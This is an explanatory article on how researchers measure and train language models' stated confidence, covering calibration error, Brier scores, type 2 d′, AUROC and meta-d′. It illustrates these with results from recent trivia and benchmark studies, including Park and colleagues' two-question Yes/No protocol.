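# Training language models to report confidence that tracks correctness: two-question elicitation and evolution strategies

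## Why a model's stated confidence can differ from what it knows

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. When someone asks it how sure it is of an answer, its reply, whether a percentage or a plain Yes or No, is its stated confidence. Psychologists study the human counterpart as metacognition, which *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes. The paper gives the example of a clinical system that reports that it does not know, so that the case goes to a doctor.

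A model's stated confidence can be too high or too low for the answer it gives. Cognizant AI Lab's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026) illustrates the first error with an example not attributed to any particular model. The model answers New York when asked for the capital of the United States, and says yes when asked separately whether it knows the capital. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in tests reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. A model correctly answered lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but said it did not know when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" in front of the same question.

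Language models sometimes claim to know answers they get wrong and deny knowing answers they get right, and neither error is rare. Park and colleagues gave three commercial models short-answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and asked in a separate context whether the model knew each answer. "Knowing" in such tests means only that the model gives the correct answer when asked. By the reported rates, GPT 5.2 wrongly claimed to know the answer to about 11% of questions and wrongly denied knowing it for about 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more false denials (about 15%) than false claims (about 4%). Some of these denials may be due to the prompt, which told the models to reply No if they were uncertain.

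### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers that determine this computation are the model's weights. There are usually billions of them, and training consists of adjusting them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

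p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The first has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.69 at a temperature of 2.5. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the output is more varied.

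The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a huge body of text. Each adjustment of the model's weights makes the token that actually came next in the text more probable. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on less material and for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the desired outputs, and training makes those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

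A supervised trainer has to write down the right confidence in advance, but the right confidence depends on the model. "Ninety per cent sure" may suit one model and be badly wrong for another, so the trainer must first test the model to find out how often it is right. With reinforcement learning, the model can state its confidence first and be scored once someone has checked the answer.

### Three places to read confidence

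Token probabilities, such as a 0.9 probability that the next token is "lignite", are the most direct source of a confidence estimate, but they concern wording. "Lignite" and "brown coal" name the same thing and compete for the same probability, so a model can be sure of the fact but split the probability between the two terms. One way to avoid this is to ask a yes-or-no question. Park and colleagues ask whether the model knows the answer and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If Yes has a probability of 0.6 and No has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.75. This method requires access to the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

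Repeated sampling doesn't require such access. Someone asks the model the same question twenty times at a temperature above zero and counts how many answers agree in meaning. If fourteen do, the confidence is 0.7. Agreement is only indirect evidence of correctness, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. Sampling twenty answers also takes far more compute than sampling one. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training and testing, notes that resampling gives better-calibrated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but takes too much compute to be practical on hard reasoning problems.

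A model can also be asked to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which takes very little computation and gives users an answer they can read. But the model generates "95%" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces that number to match the probability of the answer or the agreement among samples. Small changes in the prompt can also change the number. When Scale AI reworded its prompt for OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's calibration changed.

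### Early evidence that models carry usable confidence

Two studies in 2022 tested whether models contain information about their own correctness that they could report. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured a model's confidence both before and after it answered. In the "after" measurement, called P(True), the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and the researchers took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Larger models did this fairly well, and did better when they first saw several of their own alternative answers to the question.

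P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, before it answers, of how likely it is to be correct. Researchers sampled many answers to each question, counted the correct ones, and trained the model to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, they still helped separate questions the model could answer from those it could not, but the probabilities were less reliable. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the relevant facts.

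In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". They based the training targets on GPT-3's own accuracy, so if it got a given type of sum right 61% of the time, the target for that type was 61%. The fine-tuned model stayed moderately well calibrated on types of question absent from its training, which shows that a model can learn to state a useful probability in words. It is harder to establish whether the model does this by drawing on its own knowledge, because a model that had only learned which sums look difficult would also do fairly well.

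### Why training can leave confidence too high

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote. When a writer says "I'm certain", the phrase reflects what that writer knew, so learning to reproduce it teaches the model nothing about how often its own answers are correct. Supervised fine-tuning can make this worse. If the example answers all sound confident, including answers to questions the model could not have got right, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it knows the answer.

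Reinforcement learning from human ratings may widen this gap when raters prefer a confident tone. Kadavath and colleagues saw a related effect in token probabilities. A model trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but raising the temperature corrected most of this. This suggests that the training had sharpened the probabilities without destroying the information in them. Raising the temperature does not correct a percentage that the model has already written out.

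Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the way tests are graded is a major reason models give confident wrong answers. Pretraining leaves a model with some errors that it could hardly avoid, because arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern, and a fact that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. Later training fails to replace these errors with "I don't know" because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Developers who select and train for high scores on such tests will therefore get models that guess.

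Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the question and to charge t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

The argument explains convincingly why a model would guess, but it explains less well why the model would attach "95%" to the guess. Grading answers only as right or wrong doesn't take the stated percentage into account, so it creates no direct pressure to inflate that percentage. It does leave an inflated percentage uncorrected, but the inflation must come from somewhere else, perhaps from imitating confident prose.

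### Confidence errors of recent models

A test may record a model's confidence without rewarding the model for reporting it accurately. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that Scale Labs built with the Center for AI Safety, requires an answer and a confidence from each model. Scale Labs ranks the models by accuracy, though it also publishes their calibration error, an average gap in percentage points between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures for named models as of February 2026.

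*MSQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions from many languages and cultures. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits models that answer questions as agents and has each one rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Test | Date | Model | Confidence error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 16 |
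| *MSQA* | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 (high) | 34.1 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1 |
| | | Doubao 2.0 Lite | 56.8 |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9 |
| | | Qwen3-Next | 68.2 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 46 |
| | | GPT-5 Pro | 49 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50 |
| | | Kimi K2.5 | 67 |

The three tests compute the error differently, so comparing figures across tests tells us little. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is its stated confidence (about 98) minus its accuracy (about 82%). It gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, which gives a user little help in identifying the wrong ones. In the same audit, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one. *MSQA* calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but its average gap of 34 points is large. Most models in that test were right on only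 20 to 50% of the questions where they reported more than 90% confidence.

These numbers depend partly on the questions. For most of *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Selecting questions this way makes many models look overconfident, even those whose confidence is sound on ordinary questions. Some of the answer keys were also wrong, which made Gemini 3 Pro look overconfident on some questions it had answered correctly. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed items and retested the model, its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full set and from 74 to 45 on the revised items alone.

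Calibration error also depends on accuracy. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an error of 72.6 points for Kimi K2, which answered 23.3% of questions correctly, and 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 75.4% correctly. It likens this to the tendency of people who perform poorly to overrate themselves. But the pattern can arise even if weaker models are no worse at judging their own answers. A model that stated 96% confidence on every question would show a larger error on any test it did badly on, and Kimi K2's error and accuracy add up to about 96. Accuracy also doesn't fully determine the error. On the leaderboard that Scale Labs showed in November 2026, two entries each answered about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other had 51.

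Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored fifteen models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. But on questions meant to be unknowable, models tended to state 25% even when they were right far more often.

The size of the gap also doesn't show whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked one model for its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The average stated chance was 62%, but the model resolved only nine, or 10%. It resolved about 5% of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a chance in the fifties, and three of the eight to which it gave a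 chance in the eighties. Although the probabilities were far too high, they still ranked the conjectures usefully, since a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time.

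## How calibration and discrimination are measured

The model that estimated its chances of resolving 87 conjectures was badly overconfident, but it tended to give higher chances to the ones it went on to resolve. A model can do well on either calibration or discrimination and fail on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

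### Two models and ten questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right. Model A reports 70% confidence on every answer. Model B reports 90% on the seven answers it gets right and 80% on the three it gets wrong.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

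ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Model A has a single bin, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Model B has two bins, and its ECE is 0.7 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.31, or 31 percentage points.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show a user which three answers to check, while Model B's confidence identifies all three. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) compares a similar pair of hypothetical models and concludes that ECE gives the better score to the wrong one. That is true for a user who wants to separate right answers from wrong ones, but Model A is better for someone who only wants to know how many of the ten to expect wrong.

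ECE also depends on how confidence is divided into bins. If one bin covers everything from 80 to 100%, it contains all of Model B's answers, which have an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 70%. The ECE drops from 31 points to 17, although the answers and stated confidences are the same, because Model B's underconfidence on right answers now partly cancels its overconfidence on wrong ones. Models make the problem worse by often giving round numbers. Cacioli cites Dai's finding that over 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values, which leaves most bins nearly empty.

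The Brier score, the average squared gap by which *ConfidenceBench* scored its models, needs no bins. With f for the stated confidence and c for the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the formula is:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A model that is right with probability p and states confidence f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is lowest when f equals p, so misreporting confidence can't improve the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

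Model A scores 0.21 and Model B scores 0.199, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them. A standard decomposition, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out for psychologists, shows why:

Brier = O + C − R

O is ā(1 − ā), where ā is overall accuracy. C, the calibration term, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with the same stated confidence. R, called resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both models have O = 0.21. Model A has C = 0 and R = 0. Model B has C = 0.199 and R = 0.21, so its good resolution makes up for its poor calibration. O is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, so Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are hard to compare.

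For discrimination alone, the usual measure is the type 2 AUROC. (Psychologists call a judgement about the world type 1 and a judgement about one's own answer type 2. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".) It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(f_right > f_wrong) + ½ × P(f_right = f_wrong)

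Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so it scores 1. If Model B had stated 95% on one of its wrong answers, it would have ordered only 14 of the 21 pairs correctly and scored 0.67. It would still score 1 if it had stated 2% on its right answers and 1% on its wrong ones, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

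### Measuring discrimination from Yes or No

In the trivia test by Park and colleagues, the models answered a direct question and, in response to a separate meta question, said Yes or No to whether they knew the answer. They gave no confidence percentages. Each question therefore falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the direct answer was correct and whether the model said Yes or No. For the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights, the published percentages give the following counts per 1,000 questions.

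| | Says Yes | Says No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 250 | 179 | 429 |
| Answer wrong | 288 | 283 | 571 |

The hit rate H is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model says it knows the answer, here 250/429, or about 0.58. The false-alarm rate F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, 288/571, or about 0.50. The model was almost as likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong as when it was right. Type 2 d′ (pronounced "d prime") turns the two rates into one number:

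type 2 d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, z(0.583) is 0.21 and z(0.504) is 0.01, so their difference, d′, is 0.20. Park and colleagues treat d′ values around 0.5 as low sensitivity, around 1 as moderate and 2.5 or above as close to perfect.

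Subtracting F from H directly would be simpler, but converting them to z-scores first can remove the effect of how readily a model says Yes. Suppose a model's internal confidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for wrong answers and mean d for right answers. The model says Yes whenever its confidence is above a threshold t. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d − t, so z(H) − z(F) = d, the distance between the two means. Two models with the same confidence distributions but different thresholds would therefore get the same d′, even if one says Yes far more often.

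This matters because the threshold is easy to move. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* notes that people can choose to favor the high or low end of a confidence scale, and argues that this shouldn't change their measured ability. The wording of a prompt may similarly shift which end of the scale a model favors.

### Why raw alignment misleads

Raw alignment is the share of questions on which the Yes or No report matches whether the answer was correct. It is easier to understand than d′, but it reflects accuracy and response bias (the tendency to say Yes or No regardless of the question) as well as discrimination. Park and colleagues tested three commercial models on both measures. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from their published figures.

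| Model | Accuracy | Says Yes | Raw alignment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.24% | 92.59% | 84.66% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 96.34% | 90.71% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 82.20% | 81.87% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest raw alignment and the lowest d′. It reported Yes on 96% of the questions and answered 93% correctly, so most of its reports were bound to match its correctness. It also reported knowing the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong, and it had correctly answered 77% of the few questions on which it reported No.

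Raw alignment is a poor measure of how informative a model's confidence reports are, because a model can raise its score by giving the same report every time. A model that always says Yes has a raw alignment equal to its accuracy, and all three commercial models scored lower than that. Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 92.68% by always saying Yes, two points more than it did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have gained eleven points. The untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B was wrong more often than right, so it would have scored higher by always saying No (57% instead of 53%).

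Type 2 d′ corrects for this, but for very accurate models it depends on only a few answers. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 3 Flash gets about 73 wrong and answers No for about eight of those. If it answered No for four more of them, its d′ would rise from 0.68 to about 0.92, while its raw alignment would rise by less than half a point.

### Whether type 2 d′ removes bias

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same d′, but GPT 5.2 claims to know the answer on most of its errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does so on about half. Their similar d′ values show that they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the assumption in the derivation above, two bell curves of equal width, holds.

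In 2001 Kunimoto and colleagues derived a measure of awareness from confidence ratings and presented it as free of response bias. Evans and Azzopardi examined it in *Evaluation of a 'bias-free' measure of awareness* (2007). Their calculations suggested that the measure could change when people merely shifted the proportion of high-confidence and low-confidence responses, and in their experiments it varied with response bias in every participant. Fleming and Lau describe the measure as a form of type 2 d′ and explain the fault with a result from Galvin and colleagues. If the evidence behind a choice between two options follows bell curves of equal width, the confidence in right and wrong choices can't also follow bell curves of equal width. Maniscalco and Lau, in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (2012), called the available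 measures inadequate because both response bias and task performance influenced them.

A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. If the curve for right answers has a different width, then

z(H) = a + s × z(F)

where s is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the one for right answers, and a is a constant. Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives

type 2 d′ = a + (s − 1) × z(F)

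When s is 1, the last term disappears, so d′ is the same at every threshold for answering Yes. Otherwise, d′ changes with the threshold.

Cacioli measured s for four small open models on TriviaQA, using the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens of its own answer as its confidence. Plots of z(H) against z(F) were very nearly straight lines, which supports the assumption of bell curves. The slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, which counts against the assumption of equal width. With Mistral's slope of 0.78 and the sensitivity that Cacioli reports for it, the same underlying confidence gives these results at three thresholds:

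| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.29 |
| 50% | 84% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.72 |

The spread in d′ is wider than the gap between the best and worst commercial models. A slope other than 1 could change the order of those models or the gaps between them. If all three had a slope of 0.78, then at a common false-alarm rate of 50%, GPT 5.2 would score 1.10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score 0.96 and Gemini 3 Flash would score 0.94. GPT would overtake Claude, and Gemini's deficit against Claude would almost disappear. With a slope of 1.18, the published order would hold, but Claude's narrow lead over GPT would widen, to 0.94 against 0.81, and Gemini would drop to 0.46. Neither slope comes from these models, and confidence read from answer tokens may behave differently from a Yes or No report. But the ranking by d′ depends on the slope, which can't be estimated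 from one Yes or No per question.

The formula also fails when either rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A model that always says Yes, for example, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1. A common fix is to add half a count to each of the four groups. With 1,000 questions and 93% accuracy, this would give the always-Yes model a d′ of about 0.8, although its reports contain no information.

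### AUROC as a second check

Park and colleagues chose the Yes or No format partly because people tend to drift towards the middle of graded confidence scales. They acknowledge that small fluctuations near the boundary between Yes and No can change a report, so they also computed the type 2 AUROC for the open Qwen models from the probabilities of the Yes and No tokens. Fleming and Lau prefer the type 2 AUROC to type 2 d′ because it uses every threshold and makes no assumption about the shape of the curves.

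If the bell curves had equal width, AUROC would be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. The table compares this predicted AUROC with the measured AUROC for the untrained models.

| Untrained model | Type 2 d′ | AUROC predicted from d′ | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 58% | 60% |
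| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.21 | 56% | 65% |

AUROC and d′ agree well for the 3B and 7B models and poorly for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen1.5 14B. Qwen2.5 1.5B had an AUROC of 67%, which would normally go with a d′ of about 0.63, but its d′ was a third of that. Its token probabilities contained a fair amount of information about correctness that was missing from its Yes and No reports. The 3B model also scored higher than the 1.5B model on d′ but lower on AUROC.

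Park and colleagues' training method, ESMA, raises the d′ of Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.93 but its AUROC only from 67% to 75%, so part of the gain in d′ may come from reports that make better use of information the model already had. A shifted threshold cannot explain the whole improvement, because shifting a threshold leaves AUROC unchanged.

AUROC also changes with accuracy, although it is independent of a person's overall confidence, according to *The future of metacognition research*. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses on every trial of a two-choice test. Half the guesses are correct by luck, and nobody can tell which ones, so discrimination must be zero however good the person's self-monitoring is. The same person would show better discrimination on an easier test.

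With open questions such as trivia, a blind guess rarely succeeds, so luck is less of a problem than the mix of easy and hard questions. Fleming and Lau assume in their discussion that difficulty stays roughly constant, but in a trivia set it varies. If half the questions are easy, with 90% answered correctly, and half are hard, with 10% answered correctly, a model that says Yes to every easy question and No to every hard one has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Its d′ is 2.56, near the ceiling, although within each half its Yes or No doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

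Accurate models may also find it harder to detect their own errors, because the errors they still make could be near misses. Park and colleagues report that a trained 3B model reached a d′ of 1.02, higher than all three commercial models. It answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 85 to 93% for the commercial models, so it had many more errors to detect, and probably easier ones.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

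Psychologists developed meta-d′ to separate self-monitoring from performance. It applies to experiments in which a person chooses between two options and then rates their confidence. For example, a faint dot appears on the left or right of a screen. The person's ordinary, type 1 d′ measures how well they tell left from right. If they say "left" on 84% of the left trials and on 16% of the right trials, their d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2.

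Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind these measures, then predicts how well an ideal observer with that d′ could separate their own right choices from their wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses the prediction. The researcher takes the person's actual confidence ratings and finds the type 1 d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce them. The M-ratio compares the two:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

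If a person's d′ is 2 but their ratings fit an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, the M-ratio is 1.4/2 = 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this to mean that the person lost 30% of the evidence available for the choice when judging their confidence. They call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, as distinct from sensitivity. The ratio can take extreme values when d′ is small, so some researchers use its logarithm or the difference between meta-d′ and d′ instead.

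*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues for using meta-d′ on AI systems whenever possible, especially when the systems differ in task performance. It notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is fully independent of performance and bias. Park and colleagues rule out meta-d′ for their own purpose because, they argue, it requires a choice between two alternatives, and a trivia question has an unlimited number of possible answers.

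### A study that adopted meta-d′ and then dropped it

In March 2026 Cacioli tried meta-d′ on exactly this kind of question. The study used four open models with between 7 and 9 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma-2 and two versions of Llama-3, one of them without instruction training. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer:

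confidence = (1/L) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ)

where L is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance for three of the models and added Gemma-2 later under the same procedure.

The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that Mistral had the highest d′ (1.60) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85), while Gemma-2 had the lowest d′ (0.95) and an M-ratio slightly above 1 (1.05). Ranking the models by AUROC gave the exact reverse of ranking them by M-ratio, so a developer would have chosen a different model depending on the measure. Temperature also seemed to affect performance but not self-monitoring. As it rose from 0.3 to 1.0, Mistral's d′ increased from 1.44 to 1.60 and Gemma-2's fell, but meta-d′ stayed nearly constant in both.

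By the version of 30 July 2026, Cacioli had abandoned meta-d′ and the M-ratio for open questions because a model answering a trivia question never chooses between two options. Park and colleagues give essentially the same reason. The first version had substituted correctness for the two options and confidence for the rating, so it calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio of two summaries of one table will be close to 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences mostly followed the slope s, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so the M-ratio had been measuring the unequal widths of the confidence curves.

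The disagreement on this point is over. Meta-d′ can still be used when a model makes a two-way choice, such as answering a true-or-false question, which is consistent with the advice to use it whenever possible.

Cacioli's replacement is the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right without knowing the confidence. It is unrelated to the hit rate H. I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the ten-question example, Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1.

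A second correction changed the results more than the new measure did. The program that marked the answers looked for an exact match or a closely similar string, so it often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Each such mistake turns a confident right answer into an apparent false alarm, and wordy models suffer most. Accepting any answer that contained the correct name or phrase raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points, to 56%. These are the corrected TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1:

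| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalised information | Slope s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 1.01 |

With the corrected marking, AUROC and normalised information put the four models in the same order on both question sets. In the second version, which used the new measure but not the corrected marking, less accurate models had more informative confidence, in perfect reverse order. That pattern no longer holds. The rank correlation between accuracy and information is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions, and with only four models even −0.80 is weak evidence. The corrected scores still contain marking errors. In a further human check, 18% of the answers that the improved program rejected were correct, and that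 share differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

As temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy falls in all four models, while normalised information stays nearly flat in three. For those three, lowering the temperature produces more right answers but doesn't make the wrong ones easier to identify from their confidence. In Llama-3-Base, confidence becomes more informative as accuracy drops.

Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones is useful when a system can decline to answer. If each model keeps only the most confident half of its answers, Gemma-2's accuracy rises from 63% to 80% and Llama-3-Instruct's from 58% to 83%. Llama-3-Instruct overtakes Gemma-2 because its confidence discriminates better.

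In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning from human ratings may reduce metacognitive efficiency on science and technology questions. The M-ratios behind that suggestion (1.20 for Llama-3-Base and 0.79 for Llama-3-Instruct) are now weak evidence. In the corrected data, however, normalised information on those questions still falls from 0.256 for the base model to 0.140 for the instruction-trained one, a larger drop than in any other subject. The instruction-trained model scores higher on sports and popular culture. The comparison involves only one pair of models, which differ in all of their later training, so it can't show that human ratings caused the drop.

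## Asking for the answer and for the confidence separately

The formulas for the hit rate and AUROC use a model's confidence, which depends on how the researcher asked for it. A model that rates an answer it has already written has more information than one that hasn't answered yet, but it may rate the answer too highly because it wrote it.

### The two-question protocol

Park and colleagues test each trivia question in four steps.

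1. They open a conversation with the direct question prompt, which tells the model to answer "with keywords" and then gives the question, for example "Which city does David Soul come from?"
2. They open a new conversation with the meta question prompt. It begins "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and tells the model to return Yes if it knows the answer and is sure of it, and No if it doesn't know or is uncertain. The same trivia question follows.
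3. They compare the direct answer with the accepted answers and mark it right or wrong.
4. They pair the mark with the Yes or No. If the model answered "Chicago", where the actor was born, and said Yes, the pair is a hit. "Los Angeles" and Yes would be a false alarm.

The two conversations share only the model's weights. Neither contains any text from the other, so the order of the first two steps makes no difference.

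Trivia suits this protocol because the answers are short, the model needs little reasoning or writing skill, and a program can mark the answers by looking for keywords. Keyword matching can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. When Park and colleagues asked a small model about fictional events it had never seen, their program marked 1.45% of its answers as correct. They attribute this to accidental matches with accepted answers that contained generic words.

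### Reading a continuous confidence from Yes and No

Park and colleagues use D for the confidence they compute from the Yes and No tokens of open models:

D = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

With the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, this becomes

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_Yes − z_No) / T))

where z_Yes and z_No are the scores of the two tokens and T is the temperature. All the other tokens cancel out, so only the difference between the two scores matters. If Yes has a score of 4.0 and No has 2.9, the difference at a temperature of 1 is 1.1 and D is 0.75.

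If a small change to the prompt lowers the score of Yes by 0.2, D falls from 0.75 to 0.71, and Yes is still the more probable reply. But if the score of Yes had been only 0.1 above that of No, the same change would have moved D from 0.52 to 0.48 and turned the report from Yes to No. Such cases may be common in small models. Before ESMA training, most values of D for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B lay in the middle of the range, for right and wrong answers alike. After training, D moved towards 1 for right answers and towards 0 for wrong ones.

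D has two limitations. It ignores the two tokens' total probability, so probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 give the same D of 0.75 as 0.6 and 0.2, although in the first case the model would almost always output something else. D also doesn't estimate the chance of being right. If a model has 70% confidence in an answer and follows the meta prompt perfectly, it should put nearly all its probability on No, which makes D close to 0. This is not a problem for AUROC, but a calibration measure would compare D with accuracy, which tests the model on something the prompt didn't ask for.

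### Four ways to ask

Researchers can obtain a confidence report in several other ways, which differ mainly in what the model's context contains when it produces the report.

| Design | What the model sees when it reports | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | The question and usually its own answer | Needs only one reply | The answer can influence the report |
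| Confidence asked after showing the answer | The question and a finished answer | The model can check the answer | It may favour an answer labelled as its own |
| Judgement without the answer | The question only | No written answer can influence the report | The model can't check what it wrote |
| Choice between two questions | Two different questions | Needs no threshold for Yes | Gives no confidence for either question alone |

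For one of their tasks, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, use the simplest design, in which the model gives its answer and adds a confidence score such as 0.75. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks for the answer and the confidence separately, but shows the model its answer when asking for the confidence. The model first answers a four-option question. A later prompt repeats the question, labels the model's choice "Your previous answer" and asks for one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". P(True) uses the same design.

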